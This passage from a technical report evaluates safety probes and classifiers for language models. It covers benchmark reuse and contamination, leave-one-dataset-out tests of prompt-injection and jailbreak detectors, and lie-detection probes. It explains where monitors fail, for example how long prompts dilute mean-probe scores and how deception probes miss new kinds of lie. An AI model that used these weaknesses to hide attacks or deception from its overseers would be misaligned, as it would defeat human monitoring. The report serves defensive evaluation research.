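2. If it beats the best reported so far by more than a step $\eta$, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise report the old best again.

This keeps the best reported score within about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the truth, up to a constant, however the developer uses the answers. But the developer learns nothing about variants that fail to improve or improve only slightly. A practical version calculates the step from the data as $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case difference in error between the new classifier and the old best. If the two disagree on 8% of 400 prompts, the new classifier must catch at least six more prompts than the old best for the developer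 to see its score.

With 400 prompts and 100 variants, the Ladder's error bound is about 0.3 even before multiplying by its constant, so it guarantees almost nothing. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder leads to severe overfitting on small test sets. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the sample required for an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $M\epsilon^{-3}$, where $M$ is the number of accounts a participant controls. For an error of 5 percentage points, that means about 8,000 cases per account, ignoring logarithmic factors. Small safety teams can still use the Ladder's rule of ignoring improvements within the noise, but they can't rely on its error bound.

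### What reuse has cost in practice

Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions, provides good evidence because it usually splits each test set at random into a public part, on which competitors see their scores throughout, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. The two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, so a systematic gap between their scores points to adaptive overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) covers 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, 34 of which used accuracy as the score. In most of those 34, the average gap was within 2 points and favoured the private part about as often as the public one. Five had larger gaps, of which four had very small test sets and one had a split that was not properly random. Among the top tenth of submissions, the gap was sometimes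 bigger than chance would explain, but usually under one point.

One of these competitions had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test cases. The worst-case formula allows an error of around 60 points in that case, but the best submissions lost about 1 point. Mania and colleagues attribute such results partly to similarity between the models. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who only check whether a new version clearly beats the old best are in effect running the Ladder by hand.

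Competitors do sometimes overfit to the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a Higgs boson physics competition that tuned its settings semi-automatically against the public score and fell from first place to eighth on the private data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reviewed 15 years of competitions and found that public and private scores generally rise together, with considerable variance.

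This is reassuring about large test sets but is weak evidence about small ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against adaptive overfitting. With that many, even the best of 1,000 independent variants would score only 1.3 points too high, so the simple calculation also gives small gaps. The standard error on a safety test with 400 prompts is five times as large.

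The rebuilt image benchmarks are the other well-known evidence. Recht and colleagues drew 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the collection that supplied the originals. For ImageNet they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, from a similar period, and had crowd workers check the labels. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet the results followed the line

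$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

and on CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. If years of tuning had merely fitted the old images, later models would have gained less on the new set than on the old one, and the slopes would be below 1. Recht and colleagues therefore blamed a shift towards harder images, while conceding that reuse could have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

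"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" provides good evidence that small differences in difficulty matter. The researchers measured each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who said it matched its label, and built three ImageNet test sets with average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. Accuracy on these sets differed from accuracy on the original test by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 percentage points, respectively. The first set was the main one because it was meant to match the original's selection frequencies.

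Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the match between the original and new ImageNet images was flawed. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so the selection frequencies were noisy. Earlier workers had already vetted the original images, while the new ones came from a lower-quality pool. A new photograph that scored 0.75 was therefore more likely to be a worse one whose score was too high by chance. When 40 workers judged each image, the original set averaged 85.2% and the new one 80.7%. This bias explained 8.1 points of an average 11.7-point drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 points (give or take 1.5).

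So most of the ImageNet drop does come from harder images, but the researchers who rebuilt the test introduced much of the difficulty by accident. The remaining 3.6 points could be some other shift or adaptive overfitting. Unless another difference made the new images easier, 3.6 is also roughly the most that nearly a decade of reuse added. Even that may be too high. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) tested 315 models and found that the drop shrank from 6–14% to 0–6% under a measure that accepts several valid labels per image. (The two corrections probably overlap, since ambiguous photographs are also the ones that workers disagree about.)

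### Contamination since 2024

Unlike the image classifiers, language models may have trained on their test questions, because the web text they learn from often includes public benchmarks. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested for this by writing GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new problems. They matched it to GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics, on the number of steps and on how often people solved the problems. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 13% on GSM1k for model families such as Mistral. Zhang's team later revised the largest drop to 8%, and the strongest models of the time lost little.

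*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports newer, more direct evidence. Researchers gave four base models (models before any chat training) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including the reference solutions and at least one typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

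The researchers then marked every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first of the four models to last, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. These adjusted scores are lower bounds, because a model might have solved some of the reproduced items anyway. On HumanEval, ERNIE's adjusted score of 3.7% equals the share of problems it did not reproduce, so it solved every one of those. On GSM8K, it solved about 86% of the problems it had not reproduced and 92% of those it had. If the first group was unseen, the leak added only a few points. But a model can learn from an item without reproducing it, so the leak's true effect is unknown.

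*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares scores on original and paraphrased items, and calibrates the comparison on 74 models fine-tuned under known conditions, most of them with deliberate contamination. Among 47 public models, contamination mostly raised scores without changing the models' order. The rankings are therefore still useful for choosing between models, but a safety team deciding whether a filter catches enough harmful prompts needs an accurate score.

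There are several ways to look for contamination, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists most of these:

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for word sequences from the test | The training data | Misses paraphrases and translations |
| Put a unique string in the test files and see whether the model can reproduce it | Planning before publication | Misses copies without the string |
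| Let the model continue the test | The model | Finding nothing proves little |
| Check whether the model finds test items unusually probable (membership inference) | The model's probabilities | Weak signal in modern models |
| Compare original and reworded items | Equivalent rewording | Rewording can change the difficulty |
| Compare items from before and after the model's training cutoff | Dated items | Newer items may be harder |

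Paraphrased test items are a serious gap in contamination detection. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which altered copies of test items raised scores almost as much as clean data from the same field. Small changes in wording can also alter the result of membership inference, as *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that current detectors solved only 201 of 335 test problems, or 60%. They had particular trouble with sets as small as a typical benchmark and with models that had been through several stages of training. Most safety tests are that small, and most models in use have been trained that way. Finding no contamination is therefore a poor reason to skip the discount.

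### Telling contamination from greater difficulty

A lower score on a new version of a test can mean that the old version had leaked or that the new one is harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that on 89 programming tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Either cause could explain these drops. Stronger evidence of leakage comes from a different set of tasks, where Kimi K3.1 Pro's output contained apparent rules from the hidden grading tests in 9 of 63 cases, although its instructions didn't mention them, compared with one case for its predecessor.

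Older models offer a more general check. A model trained before anyone published the original test can't have seen either version, so its drop in score on the new version measures difficulty alone. Suppose such a model falls from 70% to 64%, and a newer one falls from 90% to 78%. Stronger models usually lose fewer points when a test gets harder, as they did on CIFAR-10, so attributing 6 of the newer model's 12 points to difficulty would probably be too much. Recht and colleagues found that a probit scale, which converts percentages into positions on a normal curve, fitted their data better than simple subtraction. On that scale, the change that takes 70% to 64% takes 90% to about 87%. Difficulty then explains 3 points, and the other 9 suggest contamination or adaptive overfitting. The check works best with several old models that are as close in strength to the new one as possible.

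Human scores on both versions are useful but less conclusive. If people do worse on the new version, it is probably harder, but if they do equally well, it may still be harder for machines. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found no significant difference in average human accuracy between the old and new images, even though every classifier did worse on the new ones. So if a guardrail model did much worse on newly written prompts than on public ones, equal human scores would not prove that it had trained on the public prompts.

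Developers of a new test can avoid most of this problem by splitting it at random before publication and keeping one half secret. The halves differ in difficulty only by chance, so a later gap between scores on them points to leakage or overuse. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* reports that at least one detector needs an unseen reference set to work on small benchmarks, and the secret half can also serve as that set. With 400 harmful prompts in each half and recall near 80%, the gap has a standard error of 2.8 points, so only a large leak would be detectable. The secret half also becomes a little less independent each time developers use it to make a decision.

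## Holding out whole datasets

A secret half of a test set has the same authors, format and idea of harm as the public half, so it can't show how a classifier will handle prompts from other sources. A developer who has several datasets can get a first estimate of this without collecting new data. They train the classifier on all but one dataset, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. Researchers call this leave-one-dataset-out testing, or LODO.

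### The procedure

1. Collect datasets that differ in source and format, such as emails, chat requests and the output of software tools. Merge any that share an author or a template.
2. Set one dataset aside.
3. Build the classifier on all the others, including the choice of layer, settings and threshold.
4. Score it on the dataset set aside.
5. Repeat until every dataset has served as the test set.
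6. Report the result for each dataset, with the number of harmful and harmless prompts behind it, as well as the average.
7. Train the classifier for actual use on all the datasets.

An average accuracy of 80% could mean 80% on every dataset, or 100% on four datasets and 0% on a fifth. Users need the result for each dataset to tell which case applies to them.

Medical researchers do the same with hospitals, regions or countries and call it internal-external cross-validation. Collins and colleagues describe a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will get worse, developed from the records of 74,944 people in nine regions of the UK. Its developers built the model on eight regions, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this with each region left out in turn. The C-statistic stayed between 0.75 and 0.77, which gave them good reason to expect about 0.76 in another region like these. *Developing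 clinical prediction models* describes an HIV project that left out Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi in the same way.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested whether holding out whole sources accurately estimates performance on a new one. They had 103,438 heart tracings from five sources in China, the US and Europe. They treated one source as a new hospital, estimated performance there from the other four, and compared the estimate with the real result. Ordinary cross-validation with random folds overestimated the AUC by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the type of classifier. Holding out whole sources removed most of this bias, bringing the average error within 0.03. Individual estimates could still be well off, as their errors had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.14.

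### Fomin's test of attack detectors

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied LODO to probes that detect attacks on language models. The 18 datasets contain about 105,000 samples, 47% of them harmful. The harmful samples include direct requests for dangerous content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that the model processes, such as an email. The harmless samples include business emails and everyday instructions. Two datasets shared a system prompt, so Fomin merged them and had 17 to hold out. The main probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the end of the user's message.

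| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Above-chance performance lost | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 16% | 0.1% to 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 17% | 0.4% to 8.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 31% | 0.2% to 15.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 34% | 0.2% to 17.1% |

All four probes started near the ceiling, so the growth in errors is more informative than the drop in scores. The Llama probe put 22 times as many pairs in the wrong order on held-out datasets as it did in cross-validation. Using a much larger model did not help. The LODO figure for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.910, though Fomin did not run the matching cross-validation.

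Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new samples from a familiar source with accuracy when the probe had never seen the source:

| Dataset | Share harmful | Accuracy, familiar source | Accuracy, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
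| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (business email) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The Deepset gap is uncertain because the official test set has only 116 prompts. The range from 1 to 25 points is still far too wide to be explained by chance, and a developer could not have predicted from the cross-validated scores which datasets would give poor results.

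Datasets that seem similar can give very different results. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. The Llama probe caught 99% of InjecAgent's attacks, which are hidden in the output of an agent's tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Across the six datasets that contain only harmful examples, the Llama probe's recall ranged from 43% to 99%, so a prediction interval for its recall on the next dataset has to be very wide.

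### How a probe can learn the source

Every Mosscap prompt is an attack and comes with the same system prompt, which gives the model a secret password to protect. In ordinary cross-validation, a probe can score perfectly on Mosscap by treating any mention of a secret password as a sign of harm. In use, the same probe would flag harmless questions to any assistant that holds a password. LODO removes the benefit of this shortcut because it tests the probe on Mosscap only after training it on the other datasets. Nobody has shown that Fomin's probe learned this rule, but its training data contained many similar shortcuts that it could have learned.

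The dataset sizes that Fomin lists show how much such rules could raise AUC. Suppose a classifier ignores what a prompt asks for and scores it by the share of harmful prompts in the dataset it came from. A prompt from Enron gets 0, one from Qualifire gets 0.40 and one from Mosscap gets 1. Across the whole collection, these scores have an AUC of about 0.97, well above the 0.912 that the real Llama probe achieved under LODO.

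A probe could use the source because the activations contain information about it. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset each sample came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% using the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Guessing among the 18 datasets would be right about 6% of the time.

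Medical researchers met this problem earlier. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the combined X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The model scored 0.931 on the combined test set but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images, so much of its apparent skill came from telling the hospitals apart. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815.

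Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment that was not possible with Fomin's data. They selected 10,000 patients from each of the two systems and controlled how many had pneumonia. When both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When one system's rate was about ten times the other's, the internal score rose and the Indiana score was significantly lower than it. This is direct evidence that a link between source and label can inflate an internal score.

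Probes can also use phrasing as a shortcut. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. The probes were over 98% accurate on further prompts from the same two datasets, but caught 0% to 43% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of harmful prompts with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. In a follow-up test where GPT-4o also reworded the harmless prompts, the probes tested flagged at most 17%.

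Fomin's Llama probe did much better than this on AdvBench, probably because it was trained on 16 datasets instead of two. More varied training data makes any single shortcut less useful.

### Attempts to remove the shortcuts

If a probe relies on the source, an obvious remedy is to find the features responsible and delete them. Fomin looked for them by refitting the classifier without each dataset in turn and checking which coefficients changed. The measure, called retention, is

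$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ in the classifier trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its coefficient when dataset $i$ is missing. If a coefficient of 4 drops to 1 without one of the datasets, and holds up better without any other, the retention is 0.25. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). The cut-off is arbitrary, and moving it between 0.3 and 0.7 changes the Llama figure from 14% to 56%.

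Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on harmful ones, and mainly identified the dataset. The other six separated harmful from harmless prompts, but only because of particular datasets. One lost 97% of its coefficient when Jayavibhav was held out. A developer who only checked whether each feature was active more often on harmful prompts would have kept all six.

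Deleting all 14 features hardly changed the average AUC on datasets with both kinds of prompt, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, so information about the source is probably spread over many of them, and the classifier can work without any 14. Fomin accepts that the result doesn't show the shortcuts cause the fall.

Another possible cause is that leaving out a dataset also removes genuine information. Without Mosscap, the probe trains on far fewer attempts to extract a password, so it may not learn to recognize them. This matters little for forecasting, since new users will also bring unfamiliar attacks, but it matters for repairing the probe because removing shortcuts can't supply the missing information.

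Fomin tried seven standard repairs, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B:

| Repair | Change in overall LODO result, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the probe against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give samples from small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
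| Give the categories of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless samples | 0.0 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions was the most informative attempt, because removing 16 random ones lowered performance by only 0.02 points. A direction that separates a wholly harmful dataset from a wholly harmless one also separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the removal weakened the probe's ability to detect harm as well as its ability to identify the source. It raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset of malicious emails and lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent. Balancing was unlikely to work because reweighting cannot add harmless prompts to a dataset that has none. Fomin did not tune the repairs exhaustively, so better versions may exist.

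David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, got better results by adding a short instruction after the user's message. The instruction asked the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and they took the activations from the end of the instruction. On nine held-out datasets, the average AUC rose by 3.8 points for a Llama model (from 89.8 to 93.6), 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model that had less room to improve. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the Llama probe's average recall rose from 31% to 51%, so it still missed about half of the attacks.

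Changing the training data looks more promising than correcting for it afterwards. Equalizing pneumonia rates removed the problem in the X-ray experiment, and the equivalent for probes is to collect both harmful and harmless prompts from every source. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or real use. Ordinary probes labelled more than 94% of prompts in the real-use category as tests when those prompts had a benchmark's format. Probes trained on pairs that separated format from context learned the intended distinction. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) also uses matched pairs, because in many public safety datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label.

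### Wholly harmful and wholly harmless datasets

Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only harmful prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so AUC can't be computed on any of these 11 alone. Fomin therefore pooled the predictions from all the datasets. Judging by the datasets' sizes, about 98% of the harmful-harmless pairs in the pool combine prompts from different datasets.

Pooling makes cross-validation look too good, because the source helps sort nearly every pair. It can also make LODO look too bad, because a different version of the probe scores each held-out dataset, and the versions may use different scales. If one version gives harmful prompts 0.6 and harmless ones 0.2, while another gives 0.9 and 0.7, each ranks its own dataset perfectly. But in the pool, the first version's harmful prompts at 0.6 rank below the second's harmless ones at 0.7.

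In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) saw this happen when they ran LODO on 29 datasets, only seven of which contained both kinds of prompt. On those seven, one probe design had an average AUC of 0.844 when they scored each dataset separately and 0.747 when they pooled the predictions. Across five designs, the average of the separate scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, compared with 0.998 for the simplest design in ordinary cross-validation. This repetition is useful but not independent, because Fomin worked on both studies and they share many datasets.

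Fomin checked this by looking only at datasets with both harmful and harmless prompts, leaving out one that is 95% harmful. On the remaining five, the gap between cross-validation and LODO averaged 12.5 points, weighted by size, and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2. Test sets with only one kind of prompt therefore can't fully explain the gap. Half of Jayavibhav is harmful, so recognising the source doesn't help sort its prompts, yet it had the largest gap of the six datasets with official test sets. The probe must have learned something that separates harmful from harmless prompts within Jayavibhav and that it doesn't learn from the other datasets. That could be a habit of phrasing or a different standard for what counts as harmful.

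Part of the loss in accuracy also comes from the alarm threshold. Fomin kept it at 0.5 throughout, but the best value for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

The 95% confidence interval for the Llama probe's LODO result, 0.911 to 0.915, is misleadingly narrow because it accounts for the choice of 105,000 samples but not the choice of 17 datasets. A different 17 could easily give a result several points higher or lower. David and Fomin partly avoid the problem by calculating an AUC for each harmful dataset against the same pool of harmless prompts. The scores still come from different versions of the probe, so David and Fomin rely more on the changes between methods than on the absolute figures.

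### When LODO is too kind or too harsh

LODO overestimates accuracy on new data when the datasets share a method, because the training data then still contain examples closely related to the test set. Fomin measured this by leaving out whole categories. The probe's accuracy on harmful requests was 71% when AdvBench and HarmBench were held out one at a time, but 45% when both were held out together. Leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about a point for jailbreaks and for injections, so the datasets in those categories had less in common.

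Samples copied across datasets have a similar effect. Fomin found that 10.5% of the samples had an exact duplicate in another dataset, all of them harmless prompts, and expects that removing them would widen the gap. Developers should first remove these duplicates. They can also train a classifier to name the dataset each sample came from, as Fomin did, and treat any datasets it confuses as a single family.

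Using LODO results to choose between probes reintroduces selection bias, which inflates the winner's score. Fomin selected the layer for the Gemma and Qwen models this way, so their LODO figures are probably a little too high. Leinonen and colleagues suggest nesting the procedure, as in nested cross-validation. Even then, the test covers only attacks that have already been collected, and Fomin warns that a small gap doesn't show how well the probe would work against people who adapt their attacks to it.

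In other cases LODO underestimates a classifier's performance. With only two or three sources, as Leinonen and colleagues point out, leaving one out removes much of the variety from training, and the final classifier will probably do better than the estimate. Differing definitions of harm can also lower the estimate. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that safety classifiers trained on one dataset caught most harmful prompts in others but also flagged many that those datasets label harmless, mainly because the datasets seemed to use different thresholds for harm. A classifier then loses points for following its own developer's definition. Reading a sample of the errors usually shows whether this has happened.

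Some held-out datasets don't resemble anything the classifier will receive in use. David and colleagues held out 2,500 harmless conversations in which an assistant uses software tools over several turns. All five probe designs flagged at least 97% of them, possibly because the other data on agents consisted largely of attacks. A company whose chatbot has no tools can disregard this result, but a company that sells agents has reason not to use the probe. Developers can give more weight to the datasets that most resemble their expected traffic, provided they choose the weights before seeing the scores, but weighting can't account for prompts that no dataset represents. Similarly, *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* notes that leaving out each hospital in turn does not guarantee that a model will work in a kind of hospital that was never in the data.

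## Testing probes under the changes that deployment brings

A held-out dataset usually differs from the training data in several ways. Its prompts may be longer, cover another topic and come from different people, so a developer can't tell which difference caused a low score. Developers who know roughly how people will use the monitored model can learn more by listing the changes they expect and testing each one separately.

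| Change | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Length | Put the same harmful requests into long harmless documents |
| Number of turns | Spread the same requests over several messages |
| Topic | Keep the format and hold out one subject |
| Source of the text | Compare text by the monitored model with text by people or other models |
| Type of behaviour | Train on one kind of lie or attack and test on another |
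| Model version | Run the same labelled prompts through the old and the new model |

The harmless examples have to change along with the harmful ones. If only the attacks are long, the test can't measure how many false alarms long documents cause.

### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They left four of the nine test conditions out of training and made the other five differ from the training data. For example, they took ordinary harmless prompts for training from one Google product and the rest from another. They set the alarm threshold on non-coding prompts and tested only on coding prompts.

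For the long-context tests, they added whole code repositories to a harmful request until the prompt approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens (words or pieces of words). They placed the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

The table shows four of their designs, all trained without long prompts. The mean probe is linear and averages its score over all tokens. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight. The maximum probe trains in the same way but uses only the highest-scoring tokens when it runs. The rolling probe takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens.

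| Condition | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Long context | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 2.7% | 26.3% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 47.6% | 43.4% | 3.9% | 42.5% |
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
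| Long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 1.2% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% | 6.7% |
| Security talk over several turns | 8.2% | 3.3% | 70.5% | 11.5% |

The four designs perform similarly on short attacks, but the mean and attention probes miss nearly all attacks in long contexts. The paper says at one point that attention probes raise too many alarms on long contexts, but in its results the attention probe it tested raised none. The long attacks also contain different requests from the short ones, but that difference could hardly explain a gap of 78 points.

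The jailbreak test is a cleaner comparison because it uses the same requests as the short test, with a jailbreak applied to each. The attention probe missed 10.0% of the plain requests and only 2.4% of the jailbroken ones, perhaps because the odd wording of a jailbreak makes it easier to detect. A change that a developer expects to raise a probe's miss rate may therefore lower it.

A probe can also do poorly on a condition it was trained on. The training data included attacks spread over several turns, but the attention probe still missed 35.9% of new attacks of this kind.

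A single overall figure hides most of this. Kramár and colleagues combine the nine error rates into a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. By that measure the mean probe has an error of 6.2%, even though it misses 99% of the attacks in long documents. A company whose users paste in whole codebases needs the error rate for long documents.

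Splitting a test by condition also leaves fewer cases in each part. The published false alarm rates for multi-turn conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, so that set probably has only 61 conversations. The rolling probe's 11.5% rate would then come from seven false alarms and have a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 22%.

Language models that act as classifiers can also miss more attacks when the attacks are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and 6.1% of long ones.

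### Why a long prompt hides a short attack

The mean probe gives a prompt of $n$ tokens the score

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ holds the probe's weights. Suppose each harmful token scores +4, each ordinary token scores −2, and the alarm sounds above 0. A prompt with 50 tokens of each kind averages +1 and sets off the alarm. If the same 50 harmful tokens sit among 900,000 ordinary ones, the average is −1.9997, almost the same as for harmless text. Each harmful token would need a score of about 36,000 to bring the average up to 0.

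An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$f = \frac{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot y_j}}$$

Here $y_j$ is a processed version of the activation, $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines the token's score. Suppose a harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one ($e^5$). In the short prompt, the harmful tokens then hold 99% of the total weight, so increasing the difference further would barely improve the probe's performance in training. Among 900,000 ordinary tokens, the same harmful tokens hold 0.8%. Each would need 18,000 times the weight of an ordinary token for them to hold half the total.

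Taking a maximum avoids the problem because ordinary tokens, however many there are, can't lower the highest score. The design that Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax does this for several sets of weights $v_h$, known as heads, and adds up the results:

$$f = \sum_{h} \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

However, every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm at 100 tokens and about a 59% chance at 900,000. In the table, the maximum probe missed no attacks in long contexts but raised false alarms on 44% of long ordinary prompts. Using the maximum in training as well reduced that rate to 7.8%, but a version with 20 heads had a rate of 82%.

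The rolling probe is a compromise that scores text in windows of ten tokens. A harmful phrase can fill a window and keep its full score however long the document is, while the nine ordinary tokens around a single outlier token usually offset it. This reduced missed long attacks to 3.0%, with false alarms at 1.2%. Training the attention probe on long prompts instead reduced its misses to 1.3% but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

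The rolling probe fixed the length problem but little else. It missed about as many red-teaming attacks as the ordinary attention probe. Kramár and colleagues chose it for further work after seeing these test results, so the results probably overstate its performance slightly.

Passing uncertain cases to a language model could reduce errors further. But this setup lets a prompt through without that check if the probe's score is low enough, and dilution gives long attacks scores that low. It therefore helps only if the probe can already handle long prompts.

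Trying more random starting points helps much less than choosing a better design. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 starting points, or seeds, and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average and by 0.3 in the median case. Moving from the mean probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points. The seed with the best test result was often much better than the one they picked, which is unsurprising because the validation data contained only short prompts and gave no evidence of how each seed would perform on other inputs.

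### Deception probes and new kinds of lie

Probes for lies have to detect a wider range of behaviour than probes for cyberattacks. A model may lie because it was instructed to, because it is playing a role, or because its training rewarded it for hiding something. Developers usually train probes on the first kind of lie because it is easy to produce.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026) measured how well such probes transfer. They used Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies from open models, and trained probes for four of those models on replies where the system prompt told the model to lie about simple facts. They put all the replies about a given fact in either the training data or the test data. On new facts, the average AUROC was 0.99 with the largest training sets and full access to the models' internals.

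They then tried the probes on three other kinds of lie. In the first, the model denies knowing something to a user who has stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it gives such a user a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. The probes' average AUROC was 0.67, so they lost 65% of their above-chance performance. On the second kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral were at chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47.

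Training on more data made the probes generalize slightly worse. When they could read hidden layers, AUROC on familiar lies kept rising with more examples, while AUROC on new kinds of lie held steady up to about 560 examples and then declined. A developer who measured only AUROC on familiar lies would have missed the decline.

AUROC understates the loss for a filter that has to keep false alarms rare. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports both AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate for probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were meant to detect deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and high-stakes situations, where a mistake could do serious damage. For each behaviour, the table shows the probe that scored best on familiar data. Three probes tied for deception, so the table shows the one of these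 that transferred best to role-play.

| Behaviour | New test data | AUROC, familiar to new | Recall at 1% false positives, familiar to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Real conversations instead of synthetic prompts | 0.996 to 0.755 | 94.4% to 7.3% |
| Sycophancy | Arithmetic instead of facts and translations | 0.976 to 0.879 | 86.2% to 20.0% |
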